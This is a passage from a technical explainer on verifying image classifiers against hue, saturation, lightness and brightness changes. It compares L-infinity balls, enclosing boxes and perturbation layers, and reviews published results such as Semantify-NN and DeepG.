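The sensible rule is easier to find for black and white, and it is to set 0/0 to 0 in the lightness formula. Black then becomes the grey (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) when t = 0.2. Python's convention gives the same grey, because a saturation of 0 means no chroma at any lightness.

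The formulas published by Mohapatra and colleagues make no exception for grey pixels. *Semantify-NN* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2020), the guide to their published code, lists the three HSL changes as "hue", "saturate" and "lighten". It gives settings for the range to test and the size of the parts into which the range is divided, but none for grey. The example command tests hue shifts up to 3, which is half a turn of the colour wheel.

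The rule for greys affects what a certificate covers. Suppose the saturation of a black-and-white photograph can range from 0 to 0.3. If greys stay grey, every image in the set is identical to the original, so running the network once is enough. Under Python's convention, the photograph turns redder as saturation increases, and the verifier has to prove that the classification stays the same throughout. A certificate for the first rule does not cover these redder images, so it is no use for a system that applies the second.

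### Almost-grey pixels

Near grey, a change of saturation can turn a small difference between pixels into a large one, and no convention prevents this. The pixel (0.51, 0.50, 0.50) has a chroma of 0.01, a saturation of about 0.01 and a well-defined hue of 0. Adding 0.3 to its saturation multiplies its chroma by about 31, giving roughly (0.66, 0.35, 0.35), a distinct red. The same change turns the pixel (0.50, 0.51, 0.50), which has hue 2, into roughly (0.35, 0.66, 0.35), a distinct green. The two pixels differed by 0.01 in the red and green channels before the change and differ by 0.31 after it.

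A saturation change of 0.3 moves even the 8-bit levels (128, 127, 127) and (127, 128, 127) just as far apart, although they differ by the smallest possible amount and look identical to most people. A grey wall or road surface in a real photograph contains many such pixels, with hues that come largely from sensor noise, so a strong saturation change would cover it in coloured speckle.

Treating almost-grey pixels as grey would help, but only if the saturation threshold were high enough. W3C's *CSS Color Module Level 4*, the standard for colours on web pages, ignores the hue of an HSL colour when its saturation is at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 100. The least saturated 8-bit colour that isn't exactly grey has a saturation of 0.39, so this threshold only affects greys that rounding errors have made slightly saturated. A higher threshold would keep more of the wall grey, but it would move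 the jump to between pixels just below the threshold and pixels just above it.

Lightness has a similar jump at both ends of its scale. In an 8-bit image, a pixel with red at level 1 and green and blue at 0 looks black. Its HSL saturation is nevertheless 1, because its chroma is the maximum possible at that lightness. Raising its lightness by 0.2 turns it into the dark red (0.40, 0, 0), while the same change turns a pure black pixel into the grey (0.2, 0.2, 0.2). Near white, lowering the lightness of (1, 1, 0.99) by 0.2 produces the pale yellow (1, 1, 0.59).

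Hue changes are safer. The hue of an almost-grey pixel may be meaningless, but changing it always keeps the pixel's values between m and M, an interval only 0.01 wide in the example.

None of this prevents verification, because a certificate starts from one fixed image whose hues are known, and every pixel moves continuously as t grows. The jump appears only when the starting image changes. Two photographs of the same wall, with no value differing by more than one step, can therefore lead to very different sets under a saturation change, and a certificate for the first does not cover the second.

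### HSV and blending with grey

HSV uses the same hue as HSL but replaces lightness with value, the largest of the red, green and blue channels, V = M. HSV saturation is C/V. For the orange pixel, V is 0.8 and the HSV saturation is 0.75, compared with 0.6 in HSL.

A hue shift has the same effect in HSV and HSL because it keeps M and m fixed in both. The *adjust_hue* function in PyTorch's torchvision library converts the image to HSV and accepts shifts from −0.5 to 0.5, where 1 would be a full turn. A setting of 1/6 in *adjust_hue* equals a shift of 1 in the units used here. Once the range is converted, a certificate for HSL hue therefore also holds for images altered with *adjust_hue*, apart from rounding.

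Changing the other two coordinates moves a pixel differently. Adding 0.2 to the orange pixel's HSV value multiplies all its RGB channels by 1.25 and gives (1.0, 0.5, 0.25). Adding 0.2 to its HSV saturation leaves the largest channel unchanged and gives (0.8, 0.293, 0.04), while adding 0.2 to its HSL saturation gives (0.9, 0.367, 0.1).

Image libraries often define saturation without HSL or HSV. According to PyTorch's *adjust_saturation*, a factor of 0 gives a black-and-white image, 1 gives the original and 2 doubles the saturation. The underlying rule blends the image with its greyscale copy. Kornia has a function that does the same, and its code gives the formula as

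(1 − f) · g + f · x, clipped to the range from 0 to 1,

where f is the factor and g is the pixel's value in the greyscale copy. Another Kornia function multiplies the HSV saturation by the factor instead.

Each of these definitions changes saturation by scaling a pixel's distance from a grey, but the grey differs between them. HSL uses the midpoint between the pixel's largest and smallest channel values, HSV uses the largest value, and blending uses a weighted average of the channels. Removing all saturation turns the pixel into that grey, which makes the difference visible.

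| Pixel | HSL | HSV | Greyscale blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Blue (0, 0, 1) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Yellow (1, 1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The HSL and blending definitions happen to agree almost exactly for the orange pixel. A certificate checked only on similar pixels would seem to carry over from one definition to the other, but it would not carry over for blue or yellow objects.

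The libraries also multiply where Mohapatra and colleagues add, which matters most near grey. Blending with a factor of 1.5 turns (0.51, 0.50, 0.50) into about (0.514, 0.499, 0.499), a small change because it multiplies the existing chroma by 1.5 and a near-grey pixel has very little. Blending leaves exact greys unchanged, requires no division, and is linear in f before clipping, so it seems the better-behaved definition of saturation for certification. However, it changes the pixels of a pale photograph less than those of a vivid one, and modelling a colour cast over a grey scene would need a different transformation.

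### Lab and visible differences

HSL is arithmetic on screen values and only roughly follows what people see. Smith recognised this problem in HSV, where red, yellow and white all have the same value. Averaging the red, green and blue values instead makes red a third as bright as white and half as bright as yellow. Smith recommended value for painting programs and a brightness measure for cartoons that also had to work on black-and-white television sets. Two years later, in *Perceptual Color Spaces for Computer Graphics*, Meyer and HSL co-inventor Greenberg (1980) discussed colour systems whose steps look equally large to the eye.

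The best-known system of this kind is Lab, which the International Commission on Illumination created in 1976 from experiments on human vision. Its L is a lightness from 0 to 100, a runs from green to purplish red, and b runs from blue to yellow. Equal steps in L are meant to look equal. Pure blue and pure yellow both have a lightness of 0.5 in HSL, but in Lab, according to W3C, blue has an L of about 30 and yellow about 98, which fits how much lighter yellow looks.

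Equal changes of hue angle in HSL can also look unequal. W3C compares two pairs of colours that are each 30 degrees apart, or 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 6. The blues at 220 and 250 degrees look fairly similar, while the yellow at 50 degrees and the yellowish green at 80 look very different. In OkLCh, a newer system that spaces hues more evenly, the first pair is about 6 degrees apart and the second about 36. A certificate for hue shifts up to 0.5 therefore covers a slight change in a photograph of the sea and an obvious one in a photograph of a lemon. When researchers average certified hue ranges over many test images, they combine ranges that can be numerically equal but allow visibly different amounts of change.

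W3C notes that reducing the chroma of a strong blue at constant Lab hue turns it visibly purple, which the newer Oklab was designed to correct. Describing Lab colours by a hue angle also brings back the problem near grey, where tiny changes in a and b make the angle change almost at random. Adding a constant directly to a or b avoids this problem because grey pixels then take on the same slight tint as their neighbours.

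The attack in Hosseini and Poovendran's *Semantic Adversarial Examples* shifts colours in HSV, while the one in *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, 2020) changes a and b in Lab and leaves L alone. HSL is more convenient than Lab for a verifier because all three HSL changes move a pixel along straight segments in RGB. The conversion between Lab and RGB involves powers and roots, so a straight line in Lab becomes a curve in RGB, and the pixel can leave the range from 0 to 1 along the way and need clipping.

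## Why a colour change is not an L-infinity ball

A verifier built for L-infinity balls can certify a colour change if the ball contains every image the change can produce. But such a ball also contains a vast number of other images, and the verifier must prove that the classifier gives the same answer on all of them. When the colour change is strong enough for a person to notice, the proof usually fails, often because the classifier misclassifies some of those other images.

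### One parameter against 3,072

A CIFAR-10 photograph is a single point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel value. Changing brightness by adding b to every value moves this point along a straight line as b runs from −r to r, provided that nothing clips. A hue change moves it along a path of connected straight segments, and brightness and contrast together can move it anywhere within a flat, two-dimensional region. The L-infinity ball of radius r around the photograph is a cube with 2^3072 corners. The brightness line is one of the cube's long diagonals, running from the corner where every value has fallen by r to the corner where every value has risen by r. At all the other corners, some values are lighter and others darker.

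If r is 8/255 and values change in whole 8-bit steps, the brightness line contains 17 images and the ball contains 17^3072, a number with 3,780 digits.

Mohapatra and colleagues define both sets in the same way, as the images generated by k parameters, each with its own range. For a colour change, k is 1 or 2. For the ball, k is the number of pixel values, and each parameter is the amount added to one of them. They attribute the poor results of ball-based verification on colour changes to this "mismatch in the dimensionality".

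The same parameter also determines how a colour change affects every pixel, whereas an L-infinity ball lets each pixel change independently. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, study changes that apply one function to every pixel of an image, so that pixels with equal colours keep equal colours. They argue that such changes can be large without being noticeable because shading and the outlines of shapes survive. Independent changes have to stay small, or the noise makes the picture unrecognisable. For example, adding 0.1 to a whole image preserves the difference between a pixel at 0.4 and its neighbour at 0.6. In the ball of radius 0.1, both pixels can move to 0.5, which erases the edge between them.

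### How far a colour change moves an image

Raising the brightness by 0.4 moves every unclipped value by 0.4, so the L-infinity distance from the original is 102/255. Current benchmarks use much smaller radii. The competition that Ladner and colleagues describe and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) both use at most 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 1/255 for TinyImageNet, a set of 64 by 64 photographs in 200 classes. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also uses 1/255 for a reduced version of ImageNet. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) tests certificates at up to 16/255, which is less than a sixth of the brightness change.

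Certification is difficult even at small radii. The better of the two TinyImageNet networks in the competition benchmark has a certified accuracy of 28.35% at a radius of 1/255.

The Euclidean (L2) distance is larger still, because it adds up the changes in all the values. It equals 0.4 times the square root of the number of values, which is about 22 for a 32 by 32 colour image and about 155 for a 224 by 224 one. On CIFAR-10, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* certifies an L2 radius of 0.25, and *LipNeXt* (2026) reports results at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. The largest of these radii is 0.42, about a fiftieth of the L2 distance for the brightness change on a 32 by 32 image.

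An L2 radius of 0.42 allows a uniform shift of about two 8-bit steps in the small image and less than a third of a step in the large one. The same change of brightness looks equally strong in both, so L2 distance is a poor guide to how visible the change is.

### What a ball certificate does cover

A certificate for the ball of radius r covers every brightness change between −r and r. The proof takes two lines. Each original value x lies between 0 and 1, so clipping x + b can only bring it closer to x:

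|clip(x + b) − x| ≤ |b| ≤ r.

This holds for every value, so the changed image lies in the ball, where the certificate guarantees the same answer. The argument works for any colour change with a limit on how far it can move a single value.

| Colour change of size t | Furthest any value can move | Size that radius 8/255 always covers |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness by addition | t | 0.031 |
| Contrast by multiplication | t | 0.031 |
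| Hue | t times the largest chroma in the image | 0.031, or 1.9 degrees |
| Saturation (HSL) | t/2 | 0.063 |
| Lightness (HSL) | 2t | 0.016 |

A change of hue moves only one channel at a time, at a rate equal to the pixel's chroma, and this determines the limit for hue. The range is therefore twice that in the table for a photograph whose most vivid pixel has a chroma of 0.5. Lightness has the least favourable limit because some values change faster than the parameter. For example, raising the lightness of pure red, (1, 0, 0), by 0.1 gives (1, 0.2, 0.2).

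All of these ranges are small. A hue shift of 1.9 degrees or a brightness change of 3% of the scale is hard to see, and a passing cloud changes an image much more.

Better verifiers could not extend the ranges very far, because large balls around different photographs overlap. At radius 0.4, the ball around every image whose values lie between 0.1 and 0.9 contains the same flat grey image, with 0.5 everywhere. A classifier with certificates for two such images must give both the same label as the grey image. So if a photograph of a frog and one of a lorry both stay within those values, no classifier can be certified at this radius to label the first a frog and the second a lorry. A brightness change of 0.4 creates no such conflict, because it would only make the frog paler, with some loss of detail where pixels clip.

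MNIST is an exception because its digits are mostly pure black and white. A ball certificate at radius 0.3, the largest commonly used on MNIST, covers a brightness change of 0.3, which is easy to see.

A brightness certificate for b between −0.4 and 0.4 doesn't cover an image in which only one pixel has changed, by one step. In practice, neither this certificate nor a ball certificate at 8/255 implies the other.

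### A classifier that ignores brightness

How much a ball certificate understates the range for brightness depends on the classifier, and a linear one shows why. Suppose that the margin is a constant plus a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values, that half the weights are 0.01 and half are −0.01, and that the margin on the original photograph is 1. If value i changes by δ_i, the new margin is

1 + Σ w_i δ_i.

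As with the weighted sum in the first section, the worst change in the ball of radius r lowers the margin by r times the sum of the absolute weights, here 30.72r. The margin reaches zero at r = 1/30.72, or about 0.033, just above 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021) uses a more general inequality, in which a weighted sum of changes can't exceed the size of the changes times a matching "dual" size of the weights. If the size of the changes is the largest single change, as here, the dual size is the sum of the absolute weights.

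A brightness change sets every δ_i to b, so the margin becomes 1 + b Σ w_i. The weights sum to zero, so the margin stays at 1 for every b that clips no pixel values. Yet no L-infinity ball certificate for this classifier can have a radius above 0.033.

For linear classifiers in general, again without clipping,

brightness radius / ball radius = Σ|w_i| / |Σ w_i|.

The ratio is never below 1. If 60% of the weights in the example are positive, it is 5, and the margin stays positive for brightness changes up to 0.16. If a coin toss decides the sign of each weight, the sum is typically around 0.55 in absolute value and the ratio is about 55. The brightness radius is then 1.8, more than the whole scale from black to white.

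If all the weights have the same sign, the classifier measures how light the picture is, and the ratio is 1. With 3,072 weights of 0.01, for example, the most harmful change in the ball is to darken the photograph evenly by 0.033, so the two radii are equal. A classifier that compares neighbouring pixels, as an edge detector does, has weights that roughly cancel. Networks can do both, and their effective weights change whenever a neuron switches on or off, so the ratio has no fixed value for a whole network.

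Clipping can destroy the cancellation. Suppose all the values with positive weights are at 0.9 and all those with negative weights are at 0.1. When b exceeds 0.1, the light values stop at 1 while the dark ones keep rising, and the margin reaches zero at b = 0.165. A classifier that resists changes of brightness may also still be vulnerable to changes of contrast. On the same photograph, lowering the contrast by 8.1% brings the margin to zero, because it shrinks the difference between light and dark that the classifier relies on.

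### The enclosing box

An L-infinity ball uses the same radius for every pixel value, so it is larger than necessary when some values change more than others. The enclosing box gives each value its own interval, from the lowest to the highest level that the colour change can produce. This box is the tightest set a verifier can use if it treats pixel values as independent.

If the hue of the orange pixel (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) from the previous section can shift by any amount from 0 to 1, the enclosing box has red from 0.6 to 0.8, green from 0.4 to 0.8, and blue fixed at 0.2. Plotted with red on one axis and green on the other, the box is a rectangle, and the pixel's actual path runs along two of its sides. The corner opposite the path's bend is (0.6, 0.4, 0.2), a dull brown. No hue shift turns the orange pixel into this brown, because hue shifts keep its largest channel value at 0.8.

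Over a full turn of the colour wheel, each channel ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, and the box becomes a cube. The path follows six of the cube's twelve edges. It misses the dark grey corner (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and the light grey corner (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), but the box contains both and every grey between them. A verifier that uses the box therefore has to prove that the classifier still works when the pixel is grey.

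The mismatch gets worse with more pixels. An orange wall that fills the photograph stays a single colour under every hue shift, but the box also contains walls speckled with orange, yellow and green in any arrangement.

The enclosing box is still much smaller than the ball needed to cover the same hue shift. Since green changes by 0.4, the ball needs a radius of 0.4, which lets every value in the photograph vary by that much. A hue shift doesn't change white or grey pixels, so the box holds them fixed. Mohapatra and colleagues tried both sets as baselines, and with either one they certified far smaller ranges than with a method that accounts for how the pixels change together.

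Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, warn that the smallest ball containing a colour change causes too many false alarms, and that a box can lead to spurious counterexamples, which are misclassified images that the colour change never produces. A complete verifier doesn't solve this. If nothing clips, the smallest box enclosing a brightness range from −0.1 to 0.1 is the ball of radius 0.1. For the linear classifier with cancelling weights, the smallest margin in that box is 1 − 3.07 = −2.07. A complete verifier would correctly report an image with a negative margin, in which half the values are lighter and half are darker, even though the brightness range itself is safe.

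Treating the pixels as independent can also make a proof fail even when the box contains no misclassified image. For the two-pixel classifier from the first section, linear bounds certify a ball radius of only 0.125 instead of the true 0.25, because they allow the two pixels to differ. A brightness change keeps the pixels equal, so the neuron always outputs 0 and the margin is exactly 0.25 + b.

The usual input format for verifiers encourages the use of boxes because it gives a lower and an upper limit for each value. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, which deals with filters and time-warping, points out that intervals can't express dependencies between inputs. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 competition introduced a version of this format that can also state linear constraints, such as that all values have shifted by the same amount. Tools fell back on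 the older version when they encountered constructs they didn't support, so some verifiers may not be able to use these constraints.

### Sets between the curve and the ball

Some sets allow more freedom than a one-parameter colour change but less than a ball. The 16-parameter set in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* is one of the smaller ones. Laidlaw and Feizi's colour attack, which has more freedom, places a grid of points in the colour space, chooses a new colour for each point and interpolates between them. Greens and reds can therefore shift differently, but two pixels of the same green still change identically.

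Laidlaw and Feizi also prove that combining a ball with a change of the whole image produces images that neither can produce alone. Their theorem is for greyscale images, and the change multiplies every pixel by the same factor. For example, suppose two pixels are both 0.5, the factor can be between 0.8 and 1.2, and the ball has radius 0.03. Multiplying by 1.2 gives (0.6, 0.6), and lowering the second pixel by 0.03 then gives (0.6, 0.57). This image is outside the ball around the original, and no common factor can produce it because the two pixels started equal. Separate certificates for the factor and the ball would therefore not cover it.

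One combination of their colour attack with others cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 3.6%, even though the classifier had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on attacked images. Such training may therefore give little protection against that combination, though the attack has far more freedom than a change to a single hue or brightness parameter.

In *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, Duong, Nguyen and colleagues combine blurring with independent changes of up to 0.04 per value. On five networks from earlier work, the verifier found counterexamples for 0 to 20% of the problems with independent changes alone and for 65 to 99% with the combination. The combined set is larger, so some increase was to be expected. On TinyImageNet, blurring alone, with freely varying weights, produced counterexamples for 89% of the problems, so the independent changes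 added comparatively little.

A change of camera exposure with sensor noise would have a similar structure, with one parameter for the exposure of the whole image and 3,072 small independent ones for the noise. The change of exposure affects all the pixels together. Duong and colleagues give brightness fluctuations as an example of independent noise, which fits flicker in individual sensor cells but not a change of exposure.

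The word "darkening" can be misleading in the same way. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) test segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. For their darkening experiments, they randomly select pixels whose red, green and blue values all exceed 150/255 and darken each of the three channels independently. With a hundred selected pixels, the possible images form a box that varies in only 300 dimensions, while the rest of the image stays fixed. The box doesn't contain an even darkening of the whole picture, since that would change the unselected pixels too.

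The guarantee is also probabilistic. For three of the four networks, the result holds with 99.7% confidence for at least 99.9% of the images drawn at random from the set. If each channel is drawn independently from a continuous distribution, the images in which all selected channels darken by exactly the same amount form a line through the box, which a random draw has zero probability of hitting. The guarantee could therefore hold even if the network failed on every one of those images.

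## Writing the colour change as the first layers of the network

A verifier can avoid the enclosing box if its input is the parameter of the colour change instead of the image. Mohapatra and colleagues do this with Semantify-NN, which puts a perturbation layer in front of the classifier. The layer takes a parameter, such as a hue angle, and outputs the changed photograph, which then passes through the classifier. The verifier can treat the layer and classifier together as an ordinary network with one input, or two for brightness and contrast.

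Ignoring clipping for now, we can write the change (1 + c) x + b as a layer with inputs c and b, holding the photograph x constant. The layer has one output neuron for each pixel value x_i, with weight x_i on c, weight 1 on b, and bias x_i. The set to certify is a rectangle of values for c and b, so a verifier built for L-infinity balls can handle it without modification, and the usual file format with one interval per input can describe it. The classifier's trained weights don't change, but the new layer depends on the photograph, so every test image needs its own combined network.

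Extra layers of this kind are older than Semantify-NN. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, trace them to 2018 work by Kouvaros and Lomuscio.

### The gain in the first layer

A neuron in the first layer of the classifier computes a weighted sum of pixel values, Σ w_i x_i + a. After a brightness shift b that clips nothing, this becomes

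Σ w_i (x_i + b) + a = (Σ w_i x_i + a) + b Σ w_i.

If b lies between −r and r, the sum changes by at most r·|Σ w_i| in either direction. In the enclosing box, where each value can change independently, the limit is r·Σ|w_i|. The brightness radius and the ball radius differed in the same way for a linear classifier, but here the difference applies to every neuron in the first layer.

Suppose a neuron detects spots by multiplying one pixel by 8 and each of its eight neighbours by −1. Its weights sum to 0 and their absolute values sum to 16. At r = 0.1, the box allows the neuron's weighted sum to vary by 1.6 in each direction, while a brightness shift doesn't change it. If the weighted sum is 0.5 on the original photograph, the ReLU could be on or off within the box, so the verifier has to approximate it. With the perturbation layer, the ReLU is on for the whole range and needs no approximation,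 which also tightens the bounds in later layers. For a contrast change, the perturbation layer reduces the limit on how far the weighted sum can vary from r·Σ|w_i| x_i to r·|Σ w_i x_i|.

A verifier that keeps only one interval per neuron gains nothing from the perturbation layer, because the pixel intervals it computes at that layer's output form the enclosing box again. Linear bounds avoid this because they describe each pixel as a function of b, and the terms in b cancel when the verifier adds them up. For the two-pixel classifier from the first section, linear bounds certify brightness shifts of almost 0.25 in either direction, compared with 0.125 for the ball.

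### Clipping, hue, saturation and lightness in ReLU form

Clipping and the path of a pixel whose hue changes are only piecewise linear, but ReLU neurons can reproduce any continuous piecewise linear function of one variable. The function σ_i(v) = max(0, v − i) is 0 up to i and then rises with slope 1. Adding σ_i to another function increases that function's slope by 1 from i onwards, and subtracting σ_i reduces it by 1.

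For brightness and contrast, let v = (1 + c) x + b. Then

clip(v) = σ_0(v) − σ_1(v).

At v = 0.24 this gives 0.24 − 0 = 0.24. At v = 1.36 it gives 1.36 − 0.36 = 1, and at v = −0.06 both terms are 0.

A saturation change needs the same expression, applied to s′ = s + t. Each pixel value x becomes

l + [(x − l)/s] · [σ_0(s′) − σ_1(s′)].

For the red channel of the orange pixel (0.8, 0.4, 0.2), which has l = 0.5 and s = 0.6, the first bracket is 0.5. A saturation shift of 0.2 takes s′ to 0.8 and gives a red value of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, as in the earlier table. A shift of 0.6 takes s′ to 1.2, but the second bracket is then 1.2 − 0.2 = 1, so red is capped at 1. A program divides by s when it computes the constants for the photograph, before verification starts, so it must already have a rule for grey pixels, which have s = 0.

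For hue, let h′ = h + t. As before, each new channel value is m plus C times an entry that depends on the hue. Between 0 and 6 the three entries are

red: 1 − σ_1(h′) + σ_2(h′) + σ_4(h′) − σ_5(h′)

green: σ_0(h′) − σ_1(h′) − σ_3(h′) + σ_4(h′)

blue: σ_2(h′) − σ_3(h′) − σ_5(h′) + σ_6(h′).

Shifting the orange pixel by 1 gives h′ = 4/3 and the entries (2/3, 1, 0). With C = 0.6 and m = 0.2, the new pixel is (0.6, 0.8, 0.2), which is correct. At h′ = 4.5 the entries are (0.5, 0, 1), a violet. At h′ = 6 they are (1, 0, 0), the red where the colour wheel starts again.

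The formula fails beyond 6, because all three expressions stay constant. A pixel with entries (1, 0, 0.5), at hue 5.5, should become (1, 0.5, 0) after a shift of 1, but the formula gives (1, 0, 0). Mohapatra and colleagues define h′ as the remainder after division by 6, which jumps from 6 to 0. They point out that a verifier needs only linear bounds on such a function, not continuity. Another solution is to continue the pattern. For example, adding σ_6 − σ_7 − σ_9 + σ_10 to the green entry makes it correct up to 12.

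A lightness change needs two functions of l′ = l + t. One is the clipped lightness, σ_0(l′) − σ_1(l′). The other is the limit on chroma at that lightness:

σ_0(2l′) − 2σ_1(2l′) + σ_2(2l′).

The new pixel value is the clipped lightness plus (x − l)/(1 − |2l − 1|) times this limit. Mohapatra and colleagues define the limit correctly, but their ReLU expression for it has the wrong signs. Between black and white, the expression equals |2l′ − 1| instead of 1 − |2l′ − 1|.

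| l′ | Correct form | Printed form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1 |

The printed form would turn the orange pixel grey at a lightness change of 0, which should leave it unchanged. The correct form keeps it orange at 0, and a change of 0.2 gives a red value of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88, as before. The error looks like a misprint, but anyone who builds the layer from the paper has to correct it.

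### How much the added neurons cost in precision

Clipping a CIFAR-10 photograph takes 6,144 ReLU neurons, two for each pixel value. Most of them cost the verifier nothing, because it only has to approximate a neuron that switches on or off within the tested range. A pixel value of 0.5 doesn't clip for any b between −0.2 and 0.2, so the layer treats it exactly. A value of 0.9 clips from b = 0.1, and standard linear bounds for the ReLU give

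0.85 + 0.75b ≤ clip(0.9 + b) ≤ 0.9 + b.

The lower line is 0.075 too low at the bend, and the upper line is 0.1 too high at b = 0.2. Both lines still vary with b, whereas the enclosing box only bounds the value between 0.7 and 1.

One run of the verifier cannot cover an arbitrarily wide range. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that when linear bounds certify a set of images in a single run, they also certify every weighted average of those images. A hue shift of half a turn replaces each value x with 2l − x, and the average of x and 2l − x is l. So a single run over hue shifts from 0 to 3 can succeed only if the classifier also gives the same answer when every pixel is replaced by a grey of the same HSL lightness. Many classifiers that recognise the photograph at every hue might fail on this grey version. Splitting the range into parts, each certified in its own run, avoids averaging distant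 hues.

### What Semantify-NN certified

Mohapatra and colleagues tested the method on 200 random images per network, from CIFAR-10, MNIST and GTSRB (German road signs). The networks are small by current standards, and the CIFAR-10 ones were only 60–70% accurate, so the absolute ranges are mainly of historical interest. The comparison between methods is more useful because the network and the type of verifier stay the same.

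The two baselines were the uniform box, an L-infinity ball large enough to contain the colour change, and the weighted box, which is the enclosing box. An attack tried a grid of parameter values, and the smallest one that changed the classifier's answer gives an upper limit on the robust range.

For hue, the largest CIFAR-10 network had six layers of 2,048 neurons. The average certified range, where one unit is 60 degrees, was 0.003 (0.2 degrees) with the uniform box, 0.028 (1.7 degrees) with the weighted box, 0.347 (21 degrees) with the perturbation layers and 0.974 (58 degrees) when splitting was added to those layers. The attack succeeded at 1.456 (87 degrees) on average. For the same classifier, the certified change therefore grew from an invisible shift to one that turns red into yellow.

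| Change | Network | Uniform box | Weighted box | Layers | Layers and splitting | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | CIFAR-10, 6 × 2,048 | 0.003 | 0.028 | 0.347 | 0.974 | 1.456 |
| Hue | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.007 | 0.046 | 0.395 | 1.794 | 1.964 |
| Hue | Road signs, 4 × 256 | 0.015 | 0.091 | 0.771 | 2.310 | 2.388 |
| Saturation | CIFAR-10, 6 × 2,048 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
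| Saturation | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.003 | 0.019 | 0.169 | 0.389 | 0.404 |
| Saturation | Road signs, 4 × 256 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Lightness | CIFAR-10, 6 × 2,048 | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |
| Lightness | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |
| Lightness | Road signs, 4 × 256 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

With the layers alone, the certified range is about 8 to 12 times that of the weighted box for hue, 9 to 25 times for saturation and 27 to 47 times for lightness. The lightness figures are rough because a baseline printed as 0.001 could be anything from 0.0005 to 0.0015. Splitting multiplies the range by a further 1.1 to 5.2. In eight of the nine rows, the final range is at least 90% of the attack's value, so little room for improvement remains. In the ninth, hue on the largest CIFAR-10 network, it is 67%.

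The weighted box beats the uniform one by a factor of only about 2 for lightness but 6 to 9 for hue, because a hue shift barely changes pale pixels.

The paper's improvement factors are inconsistent. For CIFAR-10 they are the relative increase over the weighted box, which is one less than the ratio, while for road signs most are the ratio itself. The factor of 51 for hue on the largest network uses the attack's 1.456 instead of the certified 0.974. The ratio of the two certified ranges is about 35.

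The averages may also be somewhat too high. Mohapatra and colleagues write that they used "random targeted attacks", which apparently means that each proof excluded only one randomly chosen wrong class. A certificate usually has to exclude every wrong class, so the range it covers would be the same or smaller.

Training on colour-changed images helped only a little. For the road-sign network, it raised the certified range from 2.31 to 2.41 for hue, from 0.435 to 0.458 for saturation and from 0.332 to 0.362 for lightness. For brightness, the team measured the certified range while also allowing contrast changes of up to 1%, 3% and 5%.

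### Linear bounds for each pixel

Another way to keep pixels tied to the parameter is to compute two linear functions of the parameter for each pixel value, one that stays below the value and one above it over the parameter's whole range. The verifier starts from these bounds and needs no extra neurons. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) uses this method in DeepG, a system designed mainly for rotation, scaling, shearing and translation.

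DeepG finds the lower line in three steps. It first samples parameter values, computes the pixel value at each, and uses linear programming to find the line that lies as close as possible below the sampled points. This line may be too high between samples, so DeepG then computes an upper bound on how far the line can exceed the true value anywhere in the range. To do this, it repeatedly divides the range and uses bounds on the slope within each part. Finally, it lowers the line by the upper bound.

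In the paper's example, a handwritten digit turns by an angle φ, measured in radians, that ranges from 0 to 45 degrees. Five samples for one pixel give the lower line 1.07 − 0.90φ. The second step finds that this line may be too high by 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02, so the final line is 0.97 − 0.90φ. The upper line works the same way.

Rotation needs this effort because it moves different parts of the picture into a pixel's position, which can change the pixel's value abruptly. On a CIFAR-10 network with five layers of 2,048 neurons, the perturbation layers of Mohapatra and colleagues certified an average rotation of only 0.006 degrees in one run without splitting. Colour changes are much closer to linear. DeepG models contrast and brightness as αx + β, without clipping, and for this formula by itself the lower and upper lines both equal the true value. Even with clipping, the ReLU layer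 already provides the best two lines for the pixel at 0.9 in the earlier example.

When a range contains several bends, lines fitted to the whole change can be tighter than lines fitted to each ReLU neuron separately. Suppose a pixel has saturation 0.5 and the shift runs from −1 to 1, so the saturation is clipped at 0 and 1. Approximating the two ReLU neurons separately gives an upper line that passes through 0.75 at a shift of 0, where the true value is 0.5. The best single upper line passes through 0.67 there.

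Balunović and colleagues tested brightness and contrast changes only in combination with geometric changes. They took 100 random images from each collection, including Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. They discarded the images that the network misclassified before any changes were applied, then compared DeepG with a method that computes one interval per pixel.

| Images | Combined change | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG |
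|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 0% | 34.0% |
| MNIST | Shearing 2%, rotation 2°, scaling 2%, contrast 2%, brightness 0.001 | 1.0% | 72.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Rotation 10°, contrast 2%, brightness 0.01 | 0% | 71.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 0% | 54.4% |

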